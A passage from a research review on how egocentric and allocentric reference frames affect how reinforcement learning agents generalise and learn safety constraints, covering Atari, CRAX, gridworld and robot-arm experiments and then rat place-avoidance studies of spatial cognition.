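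The pixel agent lost 88% of its score after the shift but only 7% in the modified games, probably because the modified games change what happens but mostly leave things where they were on the screen. In the modified *Pong* the opponent is invisible, in *Space Invaders* one of the shields is missing, and in *Boxing* the two players swap places. A network trained on pixels learns how to respond to a ball in a particular part of the picture, and after these modifications the ball still appears there. The shift moves the ball, the walls and the paddles to pixels for which the network learned other responses. In the usual design for Atari agents, the early layers apply the same filters everywhere in the picture, but a later layer has separate weights for each position, much like Charniak's fixed grid.

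The choice of games can't explain the difference. Seven games were in both tests, and in six of them the pixel agent's score fell sharply after the shift but by less than a fifth after the modification. In *Breakout*, for example, it fell from 205 to 9 after the shift and to 185 with added gravity. In the seventh game, *Ms. Pac-Man*, the modification is a different level, and the pixel agent's score fell to about an eighth of the original in both tests.

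ORBiT did no better in that new level, where its score fell from 2,449 to 214, although the shift didn't change its score. Its overall loss is only 4% because the average covers only the middle half of the results. Relative coordinates protect an agent from a change of position, but there is no reason to expect them to protect it from a change of layout. They also didn't protect the simple network from a change in the order of the list of objects. When Derstroff and colleagues shuffled the list, that network lost 85–93% of its score with either kind of coordinates, while both transformers, which ignore order, lost almost nothing.

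However, the relative agents sometimes withstood changes that have nothing to do with position. When the opponent in *Pong* became invisible, the absolute-coordinate transformer's score fell from 18 to −20, while ORBiT's went from 13 to 14. This change didn't shift anything on the screen, so invariance to shifts can't explain the difference. Perhaps the absolute-coordinate agent had learned to use the opponent's paddle to predict where the ball would go, while the relative agent had found the ball itself easier to follow, but the experiment doesn't settle this.

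Relative coordinates may also lower performance. In the original *Pong*, ORBiT scored 13 and the absolute version scored 18. Derstroff and colleagues suspect that the game is harder without absolute positions. That can't fully explain the gap, because the simple network also scored 18 with relative coordinates.

### Which object to measure from

If relative coordinates were easier to learn from because they are invariant to shifts, any object in the scene could serve as the anchor. Derstroff and colleagues built a game, *Tag*, that can test this. The agent steers a player around a square arena and tries to catch a target that moves away from it. Five harmless distractors move the same way as the target, and two landmarks stand still. After each catch, the target and distractors reappear in random places. Unlike in the Atari games, the coordinate frame in *Tag* also turns with the anchor.

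With the player as the anchor, ORBiT made 22.4 catches in 500 steps. With a landmark as the anchor, it made 1.4, about the same as the 1.8 made by the transformer with absolute coordinates. Yet positions measured from a landmark are just as invariant as those measured from the player, because they stay the same when the whole arena shifts, landmarks included. A landmark-anchored agent would therefore keep the same poor score after such a shift.

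The arena didn't shift during training or testing in this experiment, so invariance to such shifts made no difference. But the agent constantly met the same situation in different parts of the arena. Suppose there is a pillar at (1, 1) in the robot's room. The robot is at (4, 3), facing north, and a hatch is at (4, 5). Measured from the pillar, their positions are (3, 2) and (3, 4). Later the robot is at (7, 3), again facing north, and meets a second hatch at (7, 5). Their positions from the pillar are now (6, 2) and (6, 4). A network given positions relative to the pillar receives different numbers and has to learn that the two situations call for the same response. Measured from the robot, the hatch is two units straight ahead, at (2, 0), both times, so what the robot learned from the first hatch applies immediately to the second.

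This also fits the experiments by Hill and Charniak, where centring the agent helped even though nobody shifted the room after training. The invariance proof explains why a relative agent keeps its score when the frame moves. The agent seems to perform better in the first place because it reuses experience within the training room.

The anchor can be something other than the agent's own body. Measuring from the target worked almost as well, with 20.7 catches, because the distance and direction between player and target are what matter in *Tag*. With a randomly moving distractor as the anchor, the agent made only 0.7 catches. Derstroff and colleagues also trained agents to play table football, measuring from the ball because each side controls eleven figures and none is an obvious anchor. The absolute-coordinate transformer scored 73 of the 50,000 goals in its matches against ORBiT. For avoiding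 hazards, though, the body seems the natural anchor, because a robot may have many things to avoid and its own position matters for every one of them.

When Derstroff and colleagues removed both landmarks after training, the player-anchored agent still made 21.9 catches, so it evidently hadn't been relying on them to locate itself in the arena. It had no reason to do so in *Tag*, because no part of the arena was off limits. The high number of catches therefore doesn't show whether the agent could have learned a rule tied to a particular place.

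### Seeing in one frame and moving in another

In all the successful cases so far, the agent's actions matched its view. Hill and Charniak kept north at the top of the picture and gave the agents compass-like moves, while Ye and colleagues rotated the commands along with the picture. The player in *Tag* accelerates and steers relative to its own heading. *Perspective Taking in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* describes what happened when actions and view didn't match.

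The task comes from experiments with chimpanzees. A subordinate agent can take a piece of food, gaining 1,000 points if a dominant agent can't see the food and losing 1,000 points if the dominant can. It also loses 0.1 points for every step. Some subordinates received a map with fixed axes, and others a view that moved and turned with them. Within each group, some could move north, south, east or west, and others forward, backward, left or right, which gave four combinations of vision and action.

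Only the agents with both an egocentric view and egocentric actions learned the task well. They took the food in 93.4% of the cases where they should have and left it alone in 99.3% of the cases where they should not have taken it. Agents with a fixed map and compass actions scored 78.5% and 95.9%, and agents with a fixed map and egocentric actions had similar results. Agents with egocentric vision and compass actions did by far the worst, taking the food in only 32.6% of the cases where they should have, according to *Perspective Taking in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*.

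An agent has to know its heading to choose the right compass move, and the egocentric input didn't include it. In principle the agent could have kept track of its heading, because it always started facing east, every move turned it to face the direction of travel, and its network had a memory. But after 20 million training steps it hadn't learned to do this reliably.

Of these experiments, this one comes closest to measuring safety, because it penalised agents for taking forbidden food. The fully egocentric agents took forbidden food in 0.7% of the relevant cases and the agents with a fixed map and compass actions in 4.1%, roughly six times as often. The egocentric agents also took more of the allowed food, so timidity alone doesn't explain the difference. Still, the penalty was part of the reward, so a large enough gain could offset it, whereas the CRAX benchmark counts violations as a separate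 cost. The frames also stayed the same from training to testing, so the result doesn't show what the agents would have done after a switch. The rooms differed slightly too, with a 13 × 13 grid for agents with the fixed map and an 11 × 11 grid for the others, which kept their networks the same size.

The fixed map had a clear advantage in one test, where the researchers removed the navigation and trained networks only to judge whether the dominant could see the food. Networks with the fixed map were more than 90% accurate after four passes through the training examples, while those with the egocentric view had reached only about 83% after 20.

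The layout of the task probably explains this. The dominant and the food always started in different cells of the same 5 × 5 area, and the dominant could face four ways, which makes 25 × 24 × 4 = 2,400 arrangements. On the fixed map, each arrangement always occupied the same cells. In the egocentric view, its position in the picture depended on which of 11 rows the subordinate started in, which makes 2,400 × 11 = 26,400 pictures to learn from.

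So the relevant situations repeated themselves in the fixed map here, whereas in *Tag* they did so in the player's view. This suggests a limit to the case for egocentric views. "Keep one metre from the hatch" concerns the robot and one other thing, so an egocentric view makes it easy to learn. "Do not lower the load while someone is standing under it" concerns two things outside the robot. If the loading bay is always in the same place, a network may learn to judge that situation sooner from a fixed camera. The robot would still have to turn the judgement into the right movement, and the agents with the fixed map were worse at that step.

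### What people want to see

McKee, Bai and Fiske (2022) gave their reinforcement learning agents an egocentric view because it helps such agents to generalise, and cited Hill and Ye for this. Their paper, *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation*, studied what makes people like an artificial partner by having 501 people play a coin-collecting game with the agents.

In pilot tests, the human players also had the egocentric view, with their character fixed in the middle and the room sliding around it, and they reported that the changes in the picture confused them. McKee and colleagues therefore gave them a fixed view of the room, also citing earlier evidence that such views can help people find their way in virtual environments. They never compared the two views for either people or agents, so the study is evidence about what people found comfortable, not about which view leads to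 better play.

The two views also covered different areas. The person saw the whole room of 11 × 11 cells, while the agent saw five cells in each direction. The agent's view covered the whole room from the centre but less than half of it from a corner. This hardly matters in a game about coins, but someone supervising a robot through a ceiling camera could see a hatch outside the robot's view and wrongly assume that the robot has seen it too.

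## Does the viewpoint affect how well a safety constraint is learned and kept?

To find out whether an egocentric view also makes agents safer, researchers have to train similar agents on different views and count harm separately from reward. Tomilin and colleagues did this with CRAX, and agents with the egocentric camera earned more reward and caused less harm than agents with the outside camera. Each agent kept the same view from training to testing, so the experiment tests only how well they learned the constraint. Other researchers have tested whether a learned constraint still holds after the room, the size of the obstacles or the physics changes, but they did not change the view.

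### Learning a constraint from sensors and from pictures

The comparison covers three tasks for a simulated sphere called Point. In Point Goal, it has to reach one goal after another in an arena with 12 danger zones. In Point Push, it has to push a block onto a goal without entering danger zones itself. In Point Circle, it earns reward for circling a fixed centre. The circle that earns the most reward extends past a boundary, and every step outside adds to the cost.

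Some agents received a list of sensor readings, which Tomilin and colleagues call a vector. It includes the agent's velocities and readings from a compass and a lidar, which measures distances. Other agents received colour pictures of 64 × 64 pixels from a camera either on their own body or outside it. The policy received one picture at a time and had no memory of earlier ones.

Four algorithms learned from each input. PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, does not use the cost. PPOLag adds the adjustable penalty weight λ. P3O increases its penalty while the agent exceeds the cost limit, and FOCOPS restricts how far each update can move the policy. Training lasted 500 million steps, with ten runs for each combination. The cost limit was 25 per episode. The table gives the average reward and cost of the agents that learned from sensor readings.

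| Algorithm | Point Goal: reward, cost | Point Push: reward, cost | Point Circle: reward, cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO (no constraint) | 36.6, 100.4 | 64.5, 227.7 | 127.0, 45.0 |
| PPOLag | 34.3, 24.9 | 26.6, 17.6 | 89.9, 25.3 |
| P3O | 33.6, 25.2 | 47.7, 26.7 | 96.7, 29.0 |
| FOCOPS | 37.2, 25.1 | 64.3, 24.4 | 88.7, 32.5 |

With this input, the agents could learn the constraint in Point Goal without losing much reward. PPOLag's cost was a quarter of PPO's, and its reward was only 6% lower. In Point Push, FOCOPS earned as much reward as PPO with about a ninth of its cost.

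Every algorithm earned less reward from egocentric pictures than from sensor readings, and even less from outside pictures. No algorithm learned to push the block from the outside camera. The agents also had more trouble staying within the cost limit when they learned from pictures, especially outside ones, and their results varied more from run to run. Tomilin and colleagues describe these patterns in words and show the results in a bar chart, but don't give exact numbers. On CRAX's other five tasks, which involve walking robots and a robot arm, even PPO learned nothing useful from pictures.

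Reward and safety got worse together, which matters because an agent can keep its cost low simply by doing very little. In *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) found that none of their policies for simulated racing cars completed the route, and that lower cost largely reflected less distance travelled. If the agents with the outside camera had merely been less active, they should have met the cost limit more easily.

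A harder task can lower reward without pushing cost over the limit. On the hardest level of Point Goal, which has 20 hazards, PPOLag agents with sensor readings earned a reward of only 7.0, but their cost of 18.8 was below the limit. Constrained agents that were given pictures also lost reward, but they didn't reliably stay within the limit.

### Why the outside camera did worse

The sensor readings are egocentric, because lidar and compass measure from the agent's body and Tomilin and colleagues removed the agent's global coordinates. Both of the better inputs therefore describe the world from the agent's position. The gap between them must have other causes, such as velocities, which a single picture can't show, and distances, which lidar measures directly but a network has to infer from a picture.

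Limited coverage probably doesn't explain why the outside camera did worse. A camera above the agent can show a danger zone behind the agent, which an agent with a front camera and no memory can't detect. Hill and colleagues likewise found that a restricted view didn't explain why their egocentric agents did better, though they measured only task success.

The agent's changing position in the picture can't fully explain the result either. In Point Goal the outside camera follows the agent, which should keep the agent in roughly the same part of the picture, much as Charniak's centred grid did, but the outside view still came last. One possible reason is that a body-mounted camera turns with the agent and the outside camera may not. Another is that the outside camera's resolution is too low. If its picture spans five metres, each of the 64 pixels across covers about eight centimetres, so a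 sphere 20 centimetres across is two or three pixels wide. The front camera shows a danger zone larger as the agent gets closer, which is when detail matters most. Tomilin and colleagues didn't vary the resolution, so this second explanation remains a guess.

Agents with the outside camera earned less reward than those with an egocentric camera even in Point Circle, the task where the outside camera ought to have done best. The comparison used the easiest level, which has no obstacles and gives a cost only when the agent goes more than 1.125 metres from the centre along one axis. This rule depends on location, much like "never go beyond x = 8". The outside camera is fixed in this task, so a given spot in the arena always appears at the same spot in the picture. An egocentric camera needs some landmark to provide the same information.

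The training method may have contributed to this. Tomilin and colleagues randomly shifted each training picture by up to four pixels, a common way to stop a network from memorising exact pixels. If the picture spans four metres, a four-pixel shift equals 25 centimetres. Unless the boundary is visible, a fixed-camera agent can only judge whether it has crossed the line from its position in the picture, which these shifts make less reliable.

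The action frame could matter as well. In the experiment with the dominant and subordinate agents, a mismatch between an egocentric view and compass actions ruined performance. CRAX describes Point as having two action values but doesn't specify whether they push the sphere along its own axes or the arena's. If they follow the sphere's axes, an agent with the outside camera has to read the heading of a tiny sphere from a few pixels before it can steer away from anything. The egocentric agents would then have had an advantage because their actions and their view shared the same frame.

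The reward results also depend heavily on tuning. With sensor readings, allowing smaller policy updates raised the reward of three algorithms in Point Push from between 25 and 34 to about 81. A setting that suits one camera may not suit the other, so a difference in reward between the cameras could shrink or disappear after more tuning. Cost was much less sensitive to tuning. For most of the constrained algorithms in Point Goal and Point Push, it stayed within about 1.5 of the limit in all but one configuration. Tuning is therefore a less likely explanation for the trouble with cost, although these checks didn't include pictures.

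CRAX is good evidence that these algorithms learn constraints poorly from small images taken from outside the agent. It is much weaker evidence about allocentric frames, because the resolution, the coverage and perhaps how well the view fits the actions changed along with the frame.

### Adding a constraint to a skilled agent

Tomilin and colleagues also tested two ways of reusing an earlier policy on the hardest level of several tasks. In the first, a curriculum, an agent trained on the easy, middle and hard levels in turn. In the second, which they call safety transfer, PPO trained a policy on the hard level with no constraint, and a constrained algorithm continued training that policy for the second half of training. Neither is zero-shot, because both involve further learning on the hard level.

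Neither method helped in Point Goal. In Reacher Reach, where a two-jointed arm has to reach a target without passing over hazards, the curriculum raised the reward of all but one algorithm. But after safety transfer, every algorithm except FOCOPS exceeded the cost limit. In Walker Pathway, where a two-legged robot has to step around danger zones, safety transfer helped. Agents trained directly were so cautious that they left much of their cost allowance unused, while agents that started from an unconstrained policy made better use of it.

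The Reacher result suggests that retraining may not be a reliable way to repair a robot. An agent can be good at its task without having learned a safety constraint, and a long period of constrained training may not teach it one.

### What safety benchmarks show their agents

Most results on learned constraints come from a few benchmarks, and these don't all use the same frame.

| Benchmark | Usual input | Frame |
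|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Gridworlds (Island Navigation task) | A picture of the entire grid | Allocentric |
| Safety Gym | Lidar and other sensors on the agent | Egocentric |
| HASARD | First-person pictures from the game *Doom* | Egocentric |
| CRAX | Sensors on the agent; optionally a picture from either camera | Egocentric by default |

An algorithm that meets its cost limit in Safety Gym does so with body-relative input, so its score doesn't indicate what it would learn from a ceiling camera.

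Mani, Mai and colleagues (2025) used both kinds of benchmark in *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning*. In Island Navigation, an agent has to cross an island without stepping into the water. Each episode used one of four versions, picked at random, with different starts, goals and water cells. An agent that received only the picture of the grid became too cautious. After its early failures, it rated nearly every move as bad and spent its episodes stepping back and forth between two or three cells near the start, so it avoided the water but seldom reached the goal.

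Mani and colleagues then gave the agent one more number as input, its distance in steps from the nearest water cell, and it learned to cross the island. A network could in principle have calculated this distance from the picture, which already showed the agent and the water. As with Sevincel's motion planner, the network already had all the necessary information but did much better once that information was in a more useful form. The distance does more than change the frame, though, because it also identifies which cells are dangerous.

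Robots don't normally receive such a number, so Mani and colleagues trained a second network to estimate it from experience. For each state, it predicts the probability that the agent will reach an unsafe state in one step, two steps and so on, and the policy receives these probabilities as extra input. They tested this in a Safety Gym task where the agent, whose sensors were already body-relative, has to reach goals and avoid danger zones. Adding the probabilities to a constrained algorithm called CPO raised the average return from 6.25 to 11.63 but reduced the safety cost only slightly, from 1.61 to 1.49 per hundred steps.

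The number of steps to the nearest danger is the same from every viewpoint, which is useful for a robot whose camera might change. In principle, one network could estimate it from a front camera's pictures and another from a ceiling camera's, and the same policy could use either estimate. Mani and colleagues reused their network in a second Safety Gym task and report that the safety information transferred well. However, the input had the same format in both tasks, and a network trained on lidar readings can't make this estimate from a ceiling camera's pictures.

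### Lava in unfamiliar rooms

A learned constraint can fail in a new room even when the viewpoint stays the same. *Generalizing from a Few Environments in Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (Kenton, Filos and colleagues, 2019) was an early test of this. It used 5 × 5 grids with walls, one goal cell and one lava cell. An agent gained a point for reaching the goal and lost a point for entering the lava, and the episode ended after either event or after 50 steps. The rooms differed only in layout. The agents trained on up to 1,000 rooms and were then tested on unseen ones without further learning.

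The agents performed perfectly or nearly so in the training rooms. In unseen rooms, they sometimes walked into the lava, even after training on 1,000 rooms. Kenton and colleagues plot the rates but don't list them. The axis is marked from 0 to 12% for rooms that ended in lava and up to 90% for solved rooms. Agents trained on few rooms left many unsolved, so most failures were probably timeouts. They consider timeouts acceptable, but not steps into lava.

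Each agent saw one of two versions of a map with fixed axes. One showed the whole room. The other started mostly black and revealed the 3 × 3 cells around the agent as it moved. The comparison therefore varies coverage while keeping the frame allocentric. Seeing the whole map helped agents solve more of the new rooms, but the two groups entered the lava at similar rates.

The fixed map may have been part of the problem. "Don't step into the lava next to you" is a body-relative rule, but the network received the map as a flat list of pixel values, much like Charniak's original grid. An agent and a lava cell can be side by side in 80 ways on an open 5 × 5 grid, but in only four ways in a picture centred on the agent. An agent-centred view might therefore have led to fewer catastrophes, but Kenton and colleagues didn't try one.

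They also tried training nine networks separately and averaging their ratings of each action, so that one network rating a fatal move too highly would have less effect. Another remedy was a "blocker", a network trained to recognise and veto actions that lead straight into lava. Both remedies reduced catastrophes but did not eliminate them. With more than 100 training rooms, agents with a blocker solved fewer of the partly hidden rooms than agents without one, possibly because it vetoed harmless moves.

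A blocker of this kind resembles a safety filter, but it learns from the same images as the policy. If someone switched a robot's camera, the blocker would provide no independent protection, because the switch would disrupt both networks.

The remedies also depend on the type of danger. In a second experiment, the researchers' group at Oxford, OATML (2019), found that averaging five agents didn't significantly reduce catastrophes in the platform game CoinRun. A jump can end in lava about five steps later, and the agent can't change course in mid-air. OATML suspects that averaging makes the agent's successive actions inconsistent, which is harmless on a grid but dangerous halfway through a jump. Disagreement between the five agents helped predict a catastrophe one step ahead when they had trained on only ten levels. It helped less with 200 training levels or when the prediction covered ten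 steps. Such disagreement might also reveal that a robot's camera has changed, but a warning one step before the hatch would come too late for a heavy robot.

### Bigger obstacles and the same success rate

In the lava experiments, agents became less safe and worse at their task in an unfamiliar room. *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (Hao, November 2026) shows that an agent can lose nearly all of its safety without getting worse at its task. Hao trained a simulated robot arm to reach goals behind two pillars. The policy received the position and velocity of the arm's tip and the position of the goal, all in the fixed coordinates of the workspace. It received no information about the pillars, but they always stood in the same places, apart from a random drift of up to 15 millimetres, so the policy could learn from penalties which areas to avoid.

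The rule "keep clear of pillars" is body-relative, but the policy can follow it only as a habit tied to particular places. The habit also leaves almost no room for error. The ordinary reward penalises contact with a pillar and applies a small penalty for every step, so a path that passes one millimetre from the surface scores better than a longer path that passes at five centimetres. Policies trained with this reward kept an average minimum clearance of 9.6 millimetres.

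Hao's alternative adds a penalty for being near a pillar. If c is the distance to the surface in metres, the penalty within eight centimetres is proportional to

((0.08 − c) / 0.08)²

This term is 1 at the surface, 0.25 at four centimetres and 0 at eight. Policies trained with it kept an average minimum clearance of 47.9 millimetres, and their paths were about 19% longer.

Hao trained all the policies with pillars three centimetres in radius, then tested them with thicker ones. The table gives the percentage of attempts in which the arm reached the goal without a collision, averaged over 30 training runs. The last row is for a conventional planner that reads the pillars' positions and radius at every step.

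| Pillar radius | 3 cm | 3.5 cm | 4 cm | 4.5 cm | 5 cm | 5.5 cm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 92.5 | 69.3 | 32.9 | 22.8 | 17.2 | 9.5 |
| With penalty for nearness | 94.3 | 94.3 | 94.3 | 94.3 | 93.5 | 89.4 |
| Conventional planner | 90.0 | 90.0 | 90.0 | 90.0 | 90.0 | 90.0 |

With the ordinary reward, the collision rate rose from 6.5% with the original pillars to 90.4% with the thickest. But the arm still reached the goal in about 99% of attempts, because it can pass through the simulated pillars. A researcher who measured only success would wrongly conclude that the policy had transferred well.

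The policies with the extra penalty didn't detect that the pillars had grown. They followed the same paths as before, and the clearance shrank by exactly the amount that the radius increased. They were safer only because their original paths left more clearance. Hao didn't get the same effect by raising the collision penalty. When it was 25 or 50 times as large, only one or two runs in ten kept a safe success rate of at least 50% with the thickest pillars.

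A margin would also absorb small viewpoint errors. For a hatch two metres away, a margin of 47.9 millimetres would absorb a heading error of about 1.4°, and a margin of 9.6 millimetres would absorb about 0.3°. Both are far too small for a 10° error, but either might be enough for a camera that has worked slightly loose.

Hao also trained policies that could observe the pillars. Their input included the horizontal offset from the arm's tip to each pillar and the remaining distance to its surface, which is the body-relative information that the rule requires. With the ordinary reward, this information made no significant difference, and the policies collided in 13.5% of attempts with the original pillars and 83.1% with the thickest. With the penalty for nearness, they collided in at most 1.2% of attempts.

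This is a limited counterexample to the idea that relative coordinates are enough to produce a robust constraint. The pillars had the same radius throughout training, so "stay outside the surface" and "stay three centimetres from the centre" were the same rule, and nothing in training favoured the one that would still work later. The policy also still received its position in the workspace, so it could go on navigating by place. Hao's alternative explanation is that collisions were penalised so lightly that avoiding them didn't increase the total reward, even for a policy that could see the pillars. A test with relative coordinates and a heavier collision penalty would help decide between these explanations.

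### A guarantee that depends on a conversion

A learned constraint can also fail when the physics change. A robot that learned to stop in front of a hatch on carpet may slide into it on tiles. *Robust Transfer of Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Zubia, Simão and Jansen, 2025) presents a method for such cases. A "guide" first learns to move around safely in a simulator, with no task to complete, while the researchers disturb its actions in ways that include random noise and an opponent that tries to maximize safety penalties. In the new environment, a "student" then learns the real task, and the guide takes over once the student has incurred a penalty. Guides trained with disturbances tended to have lower penalties in the worst case, and some of their transfers involved no violations, which guides trained without disturbances didn't achieve.

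Zubia and colleagues also prove that safety can carry over, under conditions that bear on viewpoint. The guide understands only states of the environment where it trained, so a function σ has to turn every new state s into a familiar one, after which the guide acts on σ(s). The function may merge two states only if they are equally dangerous:

if σ(s) = σ(s′), then Q_c(s, a) = Q_c(s′, a) for every action a and every policy

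Here Q_c(s, a) is the expected total cost of taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. The proof uses σ to translate every version of the physics that the new environment might have into the guide's terms, and δ is the largest difference between these translated versions and the training physics. A guide that is safe under all physics within δ of the training physics is therefore safe under every translated version. Because σ preserves costs, the guide is also safe in the new environment, provided that the actions are the same and the new cost limit is no stricter.

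This σ is similar to the function h that recovers the old view from the new one, but it has to preserve only what affects cost. Suppose the guide learned from body coordinates and the new environment supplies room coordinates. If hatches are the only hazard, σ can be the usual conversion from room to body coordinates, as long as it includes every hatch that matters. If the robot must also stay west of x = 8, that conversion does not meet the condition, because it discards the robot's position in the room and so can map a harmless state and a violation to the same result.

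The theorem assumes that σ is given, so it does not cover a policy connected to a new camera without conversion. It also does not guarantee a useful policy. If δ is large, there may be no policy that is safe under every physics in range, and where standing still is safe, a guide that never moves satisfies the theorem.

A more common approach is domain randomisation, which trains a policy in many random variations of a simulator so that the real world seems like another variation. *SPiDR* (2025), by As, Qu and colleagues, describes this approach as practical but prone to unsafe behaviour, and proposes a pessimistic version with provable guarantees. A policy trained with random variation alone can learn to succeed in most conditions but still cause harm in some of them.

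### Swapping the cameras

None of these experiments trained a constraint in one frame and then tested the unchanged policy in the other. CRAX would make such a test fairly easy. Every task has one camera on the agent and one outside it. Both produce images of the same size, so a policy trained on one could run on the other without changing its network.

But the cost alone would be hard to interpret, because a policy given images unlike any in its training might stop moving or roll around at random. The experiment would therefore need to compare the swapped policy with a motionless agent, an untrained agent and an agent trained on the new view, and report how many goals each reached.

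Switching between egocentric and allocentric images would also change the scale, the lighting and what is in view, so coordinates would give a cleaner test. Researchers could train a policy on the hazards' positions relative to its body, then give it their positions in the room, once with a formula that converts them back to body coordinates and once without. If the conversion is exact, a rule about danger zones should hold as well as before, and any extra violations without the formula would come from the change of frame. The boundary in Point Circle could serve as the opposite case. A policy trained on room coordinates could learn that boundary, but it should start to cross it when it receives body coordinates that contain no landmark.

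## How do animals avoid danger when reference frames conflict?

In the experiments on learned constraints so far, the view stayed the same from training to testing. With rats, researchers have also taught the animals to avoid a place and then separated two reference frames that had agreed throughout training. *Converging on a core cognitive deficit* (O'Reilly, Kao and colleagues, 2014) describes an early experiment of this kind. Rats on a round platform learned to avoid the place where they received shocks. Once the rats had stopped improving, the researchers switched off the shocks and started rotating the platform, which the rats had never experienced. The patch of floor where the shocks had happened moved away from the part of the room where they had happened, and the rats avoided both.

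While the platform was still, "keep off that patch of floor" and "keep out of that part of the room" required the same behaviour, so training gave the rats no reason to prefer either rule. Hao's robot-arm policies, whose training had a similar ambiguity, relied on a rule that failed when the pillars grew. The rats had learned both rules, so they would have been safe whichever one still applied.

Neither frame in this experiment is egocentric, because neither moves with the rat's body. The rat needs distant landmarks to locate itself in the room, but it can locate itself on the platform using smells and marks on the floor, or its own sense of how far it has walked and turned. The experiment therefore tests whether a rule tied to a place still works when these sources conflict. It doesn't test whether a front camera is safer than a ceiling camera.

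### Cells for places and directions

The psychologist Edward Tolman proposed in 1948 that rats learn a "cognitive map" of a maze and not just a series of turns. In 1978, John O'Keefe and Lynn Nadel argued that this map is in the hippocampus, where O'Keefe had found neurons that fire when a rat is in a particular location. Researchers have since found other kinds of spatial cells in nearby areas. The table lists the main ones, mostly using the definitions in *Cortical dissociation of spatial reference frames during place navigation* (LaChance, Gross and colleagues, 2025).

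| Cell | Area | Fires when the animal | Frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place cell | Hippocampus | is in a particular location | Allocentric |
| Grid cell | Medial entorhinal cortex | is at any point of a triangular lattice across the floor | Allocentric |
| Border (or boundary) cell | Medial entorhinal cortex | is beside a particular wall | Allocentric |
| Head-direction cell | Several areas, including the medial entorhinal cortex | faces a particular direction, such as north | Allocentric |
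| Centre-bearing cell | Postrhinal cortex | has the centre of the enclosure at a particular angle, such as to its left | Egocentric |

Neurons in the lateral entorhinal cortex also encode space mainly in egocentric terms, according to work that Kuruvilla, Wilson and Ainge (2020) review in *Lateral entorhinal cortex lesions impair both egocentric and allocentric object–place associations*.

These cells carry much of the information in the conversion formula. Place cells correspond to the agent's position, p_agent, head-direction cells to its heading, φ, and egocentric cells to the direction of things relative to its body.

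In a 2006 review, Neil Burgess argued that the brain keeps egocentric and allocentric representations in parallel and combines them according to the task. People depend more on allocentric representations when they have moved a lot since they last saw the scene, have to remember many objects, or are in a large or familiar environment. Egocentric representations may be enough for a short reach towards something in plain view.

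Neuroscientists often attribute the conversion between egocentric and allocentric coordinates to the retrosplenial cortex, which has connections to the hippocampus and to parietal areas that represent space relative to the body. De Biase, Esposito and colleagues (2025), in *The role of the hippocampus and retrosplenial cortex in spatial memory*, tested this with 18 students. The students saw a picture of a virtual living room with a plant on the floor, then a second picture from the same viewpoint or one rotated by 45° or 135°, and judged whether the plant had moved. Their accuracy fell as the viewpoint rotated, especially when they judged the plant's position relative to the room. A weak electric current aimed at the left retrosplenial cortex reduced their accuracy only when they judged the plant's position relative to the room after a 135° rotation. People seem to find large changes of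 viewpoint harder than small ones, whereas a program given the exact heading converts coordinates equally well at any angle.

### A shock zone that stays put while the floor moves

In active place avoidance, the reference frames conflict from the start of training, whereas in the early platform experiment they conflicted only afterwards. *Functional inactivation of dorsal hippocampus impairs active place avoidance in rats* (Cimadevilla, 2000) described it as a new task, and several laboratories have used it since. O'Reilly and colleagues give a typical design. A rat walks on a disc 82 centimetres across, which turns once a minute. A computer defines a 60° sector of the room as the shock zone, and nothing on the floor marks it. A rat that enters the zone gets a mild half-second shock, then another every 1.5 seconds until it leaves. Each entry counts as one error.

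The disc turns 6° per second and the safe part of the room spans 300°, so the disc will carry a rat that sits still away from the centre into the zone within 50 seconds. In many versions of the task, the researchers also scatter food on the disc to give the rat a reason to explore.

O'Reilly and colleagues report that ordinary laboratory rodents stop improving within three ten-minute trials. *MK-801 Impairs Cognitive Coordination on a Rotating Arena (Carousel) and Contextual Specificity* (Kubík, Buchtová and colleagues, 2014) compared 15 untreated rats on a turning disc with 16 on a still one, over three days of 20-minute sessions. The rats on the turning disc walked much further but didn't make significantly more errors. Across the dry versions of the task, untreated rats received about 10 to 15 shocks on the first day, and by the third day they entered the shock zone about one to four times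 per session.

Rats evidently don't need a fixed rhythm to avoid shocks on the rotating disc. Because the disc turns at a constant speed, a rat might avoid shocks by walking against the rotation at regular intervals, without knowing where it is in the room. *Temporal and spatial strategies in an active place avoidance task on Carousel* (Bahník and Stuchlík, 2015) tested this by varying the speed. Rats on a variable-speed disc learned as quickly as the others and avoided the shock zone equally well.

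Rats can even follow a rule in each frame at once. In *Dynamic Grouping of Hippocampal Neural Activity During Cognitive Control of Two Spatial Frames*, Kelemen and Fenton (2010) trained four rats on a rotating disc to avoid two shock zones, one fixed to the room and one that turned with the disc. In the first session with both zones, the rats went an average of 24 seconds before entering one. By the fifth session they went more than six minutes, and they made only 5.5 errors in 16 minutes. They kept avoiding both zones when the shocks were off. The rats could have avoided every shock by staying in the middle of the disc, which neither zone covered, but they foraged across the whole surface.

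### When extra cues cause errors

Kubík and colleagues also gave some rats MK-801, a drug that researchers use to imitate aspects of psychosis in animals. They used five versions of the task, which differed in how much misleading information was available. The table gives the results for the higher of two doses.

| Disc | Shock zone fixed to | Misleading cues | Effect of the drug on avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|
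| Still, in the light | The room and the disc | None | Worse on the first day only |
| Turning, in the light | The room | Floor cues and the rat's sense of its own movement | Worse throughout |
| Turning, under shallow water | The room | Mainly the rat's sense of its own movement | More errors, but not more per metre walked |
| Turning, in the dark | The disc | Almost none | None |
| Turning, in the light | The disc | Sight of the room | Worse throughout |

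The last two versions are the most useful to compare because the zone moved with the disc in both, and the only planned difference was whether the rats could see the room. In the dark, rats on the drug avoided the zone as well as untreated rats did. In the light, rats on the drug made more errors, apparently because they couldn't ignore landmarks that had nothing to do with the shock.

The drug also made rats run more, which would increase the number of entries even if they avoided the zone just as carefully. Entries per metre also rose in the two versions with full conflict, but this evidence is weaker and wouldn't survive a strict correction for the number of comparisons. Still, the results are a reason for caution about giving a robot a second camera as a safety measure. If the two views imply different positions for a hazard, the robot's policy must have learned which one to use.

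### Silencing the hippocampus

Researchers test what the hippocampus contributes by injecting it with tetrodotoxin, which blocks nerve activity for several hours. Rats have a hippocampus on each side of the brain, and researchers can silence one or both.

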